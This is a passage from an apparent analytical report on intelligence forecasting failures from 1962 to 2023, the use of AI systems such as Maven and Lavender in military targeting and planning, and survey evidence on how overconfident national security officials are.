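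Combining the reports would have added little, because one department already held most of them. Showing the prime minister that officials disagreed might have helped more. The commission criticised the country's reliance on a single body to evaluate intelligence. A second body might have challenged the Concept, although several American agencies reviewed the mistaken Cuba estimate in 1962 and agreed with it.

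The commission also thought that, given the data he had, the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

Some Israelis doubt the commission's explanation. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the blame placed on the Concept to the commission's five members and points out that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. To interpret the deployments, analysts needed some theory of what Egypt wanted. The commission's more specific complaint is that analysts kept their theory after the evidence began to count against it.

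### RYAN and Able Archer, 1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to detect an American nuclear attack before it began. The KGB, its main intelligence service, called the effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what English-language readers know about RYAN's computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

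The board described a model that compared the combined economic, military and political power of the Soviet Union and the United States. It held tens of thousands of weighted elements ("over 40,000", according to Business Insider), based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data. The model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

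The model's score of 45 measured relative power. The KGB's analysts could treat it as evidence of intentions only by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Nobody could check the thresholds against experience, since no nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another. The number still looked scientific, and the board suspected that it appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But the board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

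The board may also have described the wrong computer. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, used files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, to argue that Washington had confused two Soviet systems. One, at the defence ministry, calculated the balance of power. The other, RYAN, was a KGB project begun in 1979 to test whether computers could help with intelligence analysis. It was meant to detect unusual changes in indicators such as the movements of Western politicians, the volume of military communications, blood-donation campaigns, money transfers to neutral countries and the slaughter of livestock. Colom Piella acknowledges that the German files cannot confirm the mix-up.

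The KGB knew that such indicators were a poor substitute for learning about the decision to attack. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), by East Germany's intelligence chief, records how a KGB general explained the project to East German colleagues in August 1984. He said agents should first try to obtain documents on the preparation of an attack and use the indicators where they could not. He pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might set off only some of the indicators.

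Moscow's demand for indicators affected the reports it received. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that officers at foreign stations felt obliged to send alarming information "even if they did not believe it", according to the Nuclear Museum. Officers in London had to monitor the number of lights on in government buildings at night and the price of blood, though British donors receive no payment. An analyst in Moscow who saw worrying reports from several capitals might have taken them as independent confirmation, even though Moscow's own instructions had prompted them all. A program that combined these reports would also need data on what the stations had been told to look for.

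The question of how much Moscow feared an attack centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. In two estimates the following year, US agencies wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet statements of alarm as propaganda. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the fear had been real and that the agencies had explained away facts that did not fit their view.

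Recent historians have partly returned to the earlier, more skeptical view of the danger. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it calmly. Colom Piella agrees that RYAN could not have raised an alarm in 1983 and doubts that there was a nuclear crisis at all, though he accepts that some Soviet military movements remain unexplained. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, takes a middle position. It sees no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the risk of war through miscalculation had grown.

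The newer evidence weighs strongly against the popular story that a computer nearly started a war. Wolf's note adds to the case against that story, since the KGB set up the division responsible for RYAN only in July 1984. The newer evidence is less informative about what Soviet leaders felt, because they could have feared an attack without a working computer. The most important Soviet files remain closed.

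The American estimates might have been less certain if Britain had shared more intelligence. According to Colom Piella, Britain gave Washington only summaries of Gordievsky's reports until he defected. But the full reports would have added detail from just one man, and historians now question his account of those months.

The advisory board's main complaint was that the estimates were too certain. It wanted estimates on the gravest questions to give, for each major interpretation, the probability that it was correct and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst could have thought propaganda the most likely explanation and still have told the president that ignoring a real Soviet fear would be the most dangerous mistake. Kent had opposed something similar 20 years earlier. He thought that a list of things an adversary might do was of little use to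 planners, and that constant worst-case warnings would lead readers to stop listening or panic. Giving each interpretation a probability partly answers his objection, because readers can then tell a remote danger from a likely one.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, as the United States prepared for a possible war with Iraq, its intelligence agencies issued a national estimate stating with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

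The agencies assumed that Saddam Hussein, who had hidden weapons from inspectors before, was doing so again. This made the estimate very hard to disprove, because analysts could read even a lack of evidence as successful concealment. Saddam had got rid of his stockpiles in the 1990s but did not want Iran to be sure of that, so some of the evasiveness analysts noticed was real.

American experts drew opposite conclusions from Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, a shipment of which the United States helped to intercept in 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and more likely to be casings for artillery rockets, which turned out to be right. The State Department's intelligence bureau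 agreed with the specialists about the tubes and also saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons recorded these dissents, but its main conclusions followed the majority view. A reader of the summary could easily have missed that the government's own centrifuge experts rejected a central piece of the evidence.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. The Robb–Silberman commission found that the Defense Department's human intelligence service had circulated almost 100 reports from him. American officials had not interviewed him before the estimate. Grouping the reports by original source would have shown that most of the evidence came from one person, but not that he was lying.

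In 2002 US satellites began photographing suspected chemical weapons sites more often. Analysts saw more truck movements and took them as a sign of growing activity, but at least part of the increase came from having more pictures. Software can easily correct for this if its data include how often the satellites photographed the sites, since 20 sightings in 40 images indicate no more activity than 10 in 20. If it receives only the sightings, it will report that activity has doubled.

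Better fusion would therefore have weakened the estimate in several places, but it probably would not have reversed it, because the assumption that Saddam was hiding something would have remained. In its own 2004 inquiry, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the agencies for "layering", or building new judgments on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of three independent claims and a conclusion requires all three, the claims justify only about 51% confidence in the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A staff that treats each claim as settled before moving to the next will reach the same conclusion with confidence.

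### Israel before 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, Israel was surprised again. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack in which about 1,200 people were killed in Israel and 251 were taken hostage. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages more than a year before the attack. The plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", described a rocket barrage, drones that would knock out cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers. The attack unfolded in much the same way.

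Israeli officers thought Hamas wanted to carry out its attack plan but could not. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. The army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that even its more serious scenarios involved a raid through no more than about eight points on the border. On October 7, 2023, more than 5,000 people crossed at dozens of points.

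Israeli leaders held beliefs about Hamas's intentions as well as its ability. They thought that heavy fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas, and that its leaders now preferred economic relief and work permits for Gazans. Hamas stayed out of two later rounds of fighting between Israel and another group, Islamic Jihad, which seemed to confirm this. But Hamas would also have stayed out if it was preparing a larger attack and wanted Israel to relax.

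The inquiries also criticised Israel's dependence on technical collection. The army had cameras, sensors and intercepts along the border but few human sources who could report what Hamas's leaders had decided. About a year before the attack, it had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort, the *New York Times* reported. Technical sources can cover much of an enemy's communications and still miss a decision that a few people keep among themselves. A commander with such coverage may also assume that silence means nothing is happening.

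Several signs appeared the night before the attack. The best known is that dozens of phones in Gaza switched to Israeli SIM cards, which would work across the border. Israeli agencies said this had happened before without an attack. Senior officers discussed the signs in the early hours and decided to investigate further, and the attack began at about 6.30 a.m.

Fusing the intelligence could plausibly have made a difference. The plan, the matching exercise and the SIM cards each had a possible innocent explanation, but the cards were stronger evidence of an attack when considered alongside the plan. Software that treated the plan as a possibility could have checked every new report against it. But someone would first have had to tell the software to track the plan, and the officers responsible had decided it was not worth tracking. If they had also entered a near-zero probability that Hamas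 would try it, the extra reports would have changed the forecast very little.

### Ukraine in 2022

The United States read Russia's intentions correctly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From November 2021, American officials warned allies, and then the public, that Russia was preparing a large attack. At first they said President Vladimir Putin had not made a final decision. On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces did so six days later.

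Other governments saw much of the same build-up but disagreed that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. The French reasoning was close to Kent's in 1962. Its assessment of the costs was sound, but Putin did not share it.

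American estimates of how the fighting would go were much worse. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but the city did not fall. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told Congress that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

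An enemy's capability is usually easier to observe than its intention, but this is truer of how many tanks an army has than of how well it will use them. Photographs could not show whether Ukrainian soldiers would stand and fight or how well Russian units would cooperate, whereas Putin's intention had produced orders and preparations that others could detect. Intelligence staffs can have good reason to be confident about what an enemy has decided but not about how it will turn out, so a commander should ask for a separate probability for each. Merging the two also hides the danger that an analyst who thinks an invasion would fail may conclude, as the French did, that the enemy won't try it, even though the enemy may expect to win.

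### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These histories are a biased sample, because governments investigate attacks that surprised them but seldom quiet years or false alarms. Kent wrote that formal estimates had correctly predicted what another government would do in hundreds of cases. The paradox of warning can also hide successful forecasts: if a warning leads the defender to prepare and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning looks wrong.

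Studying only failures makes it hard to tell what causes them. Suppose analysts assume in each of 100 crises that the adversary will be cautious, and are right 90 times. Investigators would find that assumption behind all ten failures and might well blame it, although it also produced the 90 correct forecasts. To show that an assumption is harmful, a researcher would have to compare how often estimates fail with it and without it, which requires including the estimates that nobody thought worth investigating. Any proposed remedy needs the same comparison, because software that would have raised the alarm in 1962, 1973 and 2023 might also have raised it in dozens of crises that ended peacefully.

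Hindsight also changes how the evidence looks. After the Cuban crisis, the CIA's inspector general found eight reports, among more than a thousand from human observers, that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three should have given anyone pause, and none of those arrived before the estimate was finished. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect. He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than other people did, even when it was false, and it changed which facts they thought had mattered. Most did not notice that the ending had influenced them.

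The investigators are not always neutral. Kent was defending his own board, and the Israeli army examined its own 2023 failure. The Agranat Commission had to decide which officers should lose their posts, and that task favours blaming a person over blaming bad luck or the enemy's skill.

Most of these estimates also used words rather than numbers, which makes overconfidence harder to judge. Even if "highly unlikely" in 1962 meant a 5% chance, the arrival of the missiles does not prove that figure wrong. Evidence of how the analysts reasoned, such as an untested assumption or a suppressed warning, is more useful for judging a single case than the outcome.

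## What is known about AI systems in military use

Armed forces already use AI to find targets in war, and officials, journalists and researchers have described this use in some detail. Much less is public about software that forecasts an enemy's decisions. The two are easy to confuse because a commander may see the output of both on one screen. For example, a map that correctly shows the enemy's bridging equipment can also carry a caption about what the enemy plans to do with it.

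### One report's path through a fusion system

Suppose a listening post near the border records an enemy engineer saying by radio that the ferries should be ready by Thursday. The post catches 20 seconds of a longer conversation, through static, and misses the beginning. Its operators log the weak signal, and the next user can usually read the log, but it can't include anything the operators didn't hear, such as an opening remark that this is a drill.

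Software then transcribes and translates the recording. The engineer's verb might express a guess, a promise or an order. A translation program compares many possible wordings but usually outputs only one, so an analyst who doesn't speak the language sees a clear English sentence with no sign of the alternatives.

Detecting objects in images raises the same problem. The software gives each possible tank a score and marks those above a threshold, so a doubtful tank may look the same on the map as a certain one. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven, the main US system, correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may do better.

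Next, the system tries to match the report to a known unit. It links the speaker's call sign to an assault-bridging company that used it last month. Armies change call signs and sometimes swap them to mislead listeners. The software may store the match as 70% likely, but the map can only show or omit the company's symbol, not how likely the match is.

A language model then condenses the day's reports and writes that "an assault-bridging company will be ready by Thursday". The model has changed the engineer's "should" to "will", and the sentence doesn't show that the unit's identity is an inference. A reader with the time and clearance could check the original if the summary links to it.

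Other software compares the summary with the way this enemy has attacked before and suggests courses of action. It ranks an attack first because bridges that are ready by Thursday fit a river crossing, although they would fit an exercise equally well. An officer then writes "most likely: attack across the river from Thursday" on a briefing slide. The commander reads that line, several steps after the note about the weak signal.

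A rough calculation shows how this can inflate a forecast. Suppose the translation has an 80% chance of being right and the match a 70% chance, and the two errors are unrelated. There is then a 56% chance that both are right. If they are, suppose the report raises the chance of attack from 10% to 31%, as in the earlier border example. If either is wrong, the report is uninformative and the chance stays at 10%. The correct forecast is the weighted average, about 22%, but software that treats the translation and the match as certain will show 31%. The gap is wider with three independent reports that have these flaws, which justify a forecast of about 63%, while the software would show 88%.

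### Maven and the war against Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find people and vehicles in drone footage automatically. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, now combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract extended the system to thousands of users at five US combatant commands. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, with Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war.

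The United States used Maven on a far larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

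One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) said the school was on lists of "verified targets" prepared before the war.

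The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, says an American analyst had doubted the target seven years earlier, in 2019. The analyst noticed that a building listed as a naval facility had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. US doctrine also provides for an optional, separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

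Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to people working from outdated information. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late November.

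These accounts are compatible, since people put the wrong description in the database and left it there, and others may have expected the software to catch the mistake. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. A user who expects such warnings will take their absence as a sign that the data has been checked.

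The same misunderstanding would be harder to discover in a forecast of intentions. Recent photographs of Minab showed a school, but photographs cannot show that an enemy commander changed a plan last week, so an outdated entry about the enemy's aims could stay in a database for much longer.

A correct detection can also lead to a wrong judgment about intent. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it that killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error was treating its passengers as a threat.

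Reporting on Maven's part in the Iran war describes finding and ranking targets, but not forecasting whether Iran's leaders would give in. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory and were surprised when the war did not bear this out. If he is right, they judged an enemy's will by what they could count. Nobody has shown that the software caused this error, and leaders made similar ones with body counts in Vietnam.

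Maven also keeps changing, which makes it hard to study. At the start of the war it included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. In October Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Even if officers had learned how far to trust the old model's summaries and suggestions, they would have to learn again with its successor.

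### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel's best-known systems also find targets. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender deals with people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found about 90% of its identifications correct. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

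Early reports also said that officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to. If so, the commanders chose how much error to tolerate, and the software applied their choice thousands of times. At an error rate of 10%, 37,000 names would include 3,700 mistakes.

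Even a perfectly accurate score of whether a man belongs to Hamas would not show what he intends to do. He could be preparing an attack, hiding, or waiting for orders that his leaders have not yet decided to give. Before 7 October 2023, Israel knew who many of Hamas's commanders were and still misjudged what they would do.

Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and informants on a shared digital map. Kahn and colleagues group it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and offer recommendations. Such tools, along with cheap drones, have made it hard for either side to hide vehicles near the front. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's top general, wrote in November 2023 that each side could see everything the other was doing.

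In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region. Some Russian units had warned of an incursion, and Russian drones could watch the border. But Ukraine had told few people about its plan, and the troops gathering on its side of the border could have been there for defense. The surprise suggests that a force can see most of its enemy's movements and still be badly wrong about their purpose.

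### Software that forecasts an enemy's actions

Most military decision-support AI is still in research and development, according to Kahn and colleagues, and this seems especially true of software that predicts intentions. One tool that did reach the field was Raven Sentry, which the US-led force in Afghanistan began developing in 2019 to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described it in the Army's journal *Parameters* in 2024. It used unclassified data such as weather, news, social media and records of past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The force stopped using it when it withdrew in 2021.

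Spahr reported that Raven Sentry was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and much faster. *The Economist* explained that when the software gave an attack its highest probability, 80–90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. By that measure, it was overconfident by 10 to 20 percentage points. The 70% figure does not account for attacks that came without a warning, so it does not measure the tool's overall usefulness.

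Raven Sentry's task was also easier than that of a staff watching an army at a border. Afghan insurgents had carried out thousands of attacks, enough for software to learn when and where they usually struck. No such record exists for rare decisions, such as whether to start a war. Raven Sentry could forecast a dangerous week in one province without information about what a particular commander had decided.

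American experiments have focused on larger opponents. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, described trials in which software detected changes in things such as the number of cars in a car park. He said this could give leaders days of warning. The warning would show that something had changed, but people would still have to work out why.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to estimate intentions more directly. Its RAID programme, in the 2000s, predicted enemy movements in simulated street fighting. COMPASS, announced in 2018, was meant to clarify an adversary's aims by taking small actions and observing the response. This approach could produce evidence that passive sensors cannot. However, an adversary who recognises the probe can fake the response, and a small provocation may change the intention it was meant to reveal.

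Chinese researchers have published many papers on what they call intention recognition. In a typical design, a neural network receives an aircraft's speed, height, heading and radar use and labels its purpose as attack, reconnaissance, feint or retreat. The researchers usually train and test the network on simulated flights that experts have labelled, and they often report accuracy above 90%. This means the network can reproduce the experts' labels, but real pilots may not behave like the simulated ones, especially when feigning an attack.

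A team at a Chinese military university went further and used commercial language models. According to the *South China Morning Post* in January 2024, the researchers gave a model details of the forces in a simulation of the 2011 intervention in Libya, and it correctly predicted the next American move. Libya is a poor test because the model's training data probably included accounts of the real campaign. These papers are evidence of research, but they do not show that Chinese commanders use such tools.

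The published performance figures for Maven cover object recognition, speed and staffing, so they can't be used to check how often its users were right about what an enemy would do next. Governments may keep classified records of this, and they have good reason for secrecy, since an adversary who learned which forecasts fail would know how to cause more failures. Because of this secrecy, generals who praise such systems and critics who are alarmed by them have similarly little evidence.

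### Two accidents with older systems

For decades, operators of air-defence systems have had to judge intent from a computer display. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing. Crew members reported a military aircraft that was descending, and the captain concluded that it was coming to attack.

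The Navy's investigation suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The displays made this easier because they did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings while the ship was manoeuvring and firing.

The 2026 paper by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treats the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the machine's output. The 2024 report says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. This second reading fits the investigation better, and it points to a clearer display as the remedy, rather than the evidence of past accuracy that a distrustful crew would need.

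During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews made the opposite error with Patriot, a missile-defence system that works much like Aegis. Patriot classified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and its batteries shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, an operator confirmed the engagement before the system fired.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace this trust to how the Army used Patriot. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Reviewers criticised the training for emphasising drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them in training that parts of Aegis could fail.

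Base rates made Patriot's warnings less reliable than they looked. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly aircraft in 4,000 for a missile, half of its missile warnings would still be false. An operator who knows only that the software classifies 99.97% of aircraft correctly may be almost certain of a warning that is as likely to be false as true.

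The Vincennes crew and the crew in the 2003 accident had minutes or less to decide, while a commander watching a border may have days to ask for more evidence. The crews were judging the intent of a single aircraft, and neither system forecast anyone's plans. Still, the accidents show that a general instruction to trust computers less would be a poor safeguard. Such an instruction might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to what its computer showed.

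### Staffs that plan with AI

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific, one of two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a planning tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The organisers discouraged the players from using it at first, and once they were allowed to, the players immediately asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play the team saw the flaw, but one member still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

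In the other exercise, student strategists proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, meaning it cannot propose an explanation for something without precedent. One omission is weak support for such a broad claim, especially since the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students missed it too. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it.

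Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal, and they report no measurements of the players' confidence. The first exercise still suggests that a team that sees a machine's plan before making its own may spend its effort repairing that plan. A staff that sees a machine's forecast about the enemy before forming its own view could likewise spend its effort repairing the forecast.

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described a US Air Force experiment in which an algorithm produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. These were plans for the Air Force's own side, and not all of the algorithm's options were workable. Software that listed enemy plans as quickly might keep a staff from settling on one too early, or it might make the likely plan harder to pick out among implausible ones.

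*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, draws on four years of observing the 18th Airborne Corps. Its main theoretical claim is that AI changes how thinking is divided between people and machines, as well as speeding it up. In older headquarters, people collected reports, compared them and built a picture of the enemy. With AI, machines do more of the sorting and comparing, and may suggest explanations. The staff spends less time assembling the picture and more time testing interpretations of it and deciding how much risk to accept.

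Using AI to sort reports could raise or lower officers' confidence. Officers who don't have to sort 400 reports themselves have more time to consider other explanations for them. But someone who has sorted reports by hand knows which ones were vague and which never arrived, and an officer who receives only a finished summary may not. Pfaff warns that brittle models, biased data, and officers who mistake a probability for a certainty can all distort a staff's understanding.

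The monograph opens with an imagined example in which sensors find armoured vehicles spread out in a way that fits neither attack nor defence. Soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and direct the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles consistent with either idea. Pfaff presents this as abductive reasoning that AI supports well, a more hopeful view than Wilcox and Metcalf's. The two views may be closer than they seem, since in Pfaff's example the soldiers propose the explanations and the machine helps to test them.

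But supply vehicles might be present in both cases, so the soldiers would do better to ask the software for signs that should appear under only one explanation.

Since past reliability is a weak guide to predictions of enemy intent, Pfaff proposes judging people, data and software together by how well they fit their environment. The criteria are whether the system represents the situation clearly, helps people form and test plausible explanations, and improves decisions through feedback. The first two would be hard to score, and a staff could meet both while being far too sure of itself. Feedback is the closest of the three to a test of calibration, but only if someone records each forecast and later compares it with what the enemy did. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that when AI is used in military operations, it matters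 less whether a person or a machine makes the decision than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

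## How well military officials judge uncertainty without AI

To tell whether AI makes commanders more overconfident, researchers need to know how well officers judge uncertainty without it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies seldom score their own forecasts, so there is little evidence. The largest study of national security officials found severe overconfidence, but the largest earlier study found that intelligence analysts were underconfident.

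### A survey of 1,894 officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). About three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. All were studying at one of four defence colleges of the kind officers normally attend when they become colonels. More than 90% of most classes took part, which reduces the risk that the sample was skewed towards people who enjoy such tests.

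Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. This gave Friedman about 63,000 assessments. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were certain, answering 0 or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, so they would have had a better Brier score on these answers by saying 50% every time.

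The same was true of the survey as a whole. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25. They knew something about the subject, since the statements they rated at 90% were true nearly twice as often as those they rated at 10%, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

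He compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events. He also compared the officials with 775 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, who took one of the surveys that the officials had taken.

| Probability given | Share true: officials | Share true: Good Judgment Project | Share true: Mechanical Turk |
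|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the Mechanical Turk group, which suggests that a career in national security does little to prevent overconfidence, though the questions may also have been hard for everyone. The tournament volunteers answered different questions, so the table does not show that they would have done better than the officials on the same survey.

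Unfamiliarity with percentages does not explain the officials' overconfidence. Friedman had some officials answer in the standard phrases of US intelligence instead of percentages, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Officials were even more overconfident on the 2,546 forecasts than on questions of fact, though this may be because the forecasts were harder.

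### Accepting whichever hypothesis is put

The officials overestimated probabilities more than they underestimated them. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 33 percentage points less often than that, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 22 points more often. This could mean that officials too readily believe whatever statement they are considering, or only that the survey happened to contain too many false statements.

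Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and gave each official one of the two at random. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram, an armed group based in Nigeria, had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, while others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. Barring a tie, exactly one of these claims is true, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held much the same views, and their average answers should have added up to 100% as well.

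Across 280 such questions, the averages added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. The officials' answers therefore depended partly on which side of the question Friedman asked them about. For example, if officials thought there was a 60% chance that Islamic State had killed more, they might say 65% when asked about Islamic State and 45% when asked about Boko Haram.

Friedman suggests two possible reasons. It may be easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and people tend to agree with what someone puts to them. For either reason, a staff watching troops at a border may give a higher chance of attack if the commander asks, "Will they attack this week?" than if the commander asks, "Will they stay on their own side this week?" Software that labels a build-up "possible attack" might have the same effect, though Friedman did not test this.

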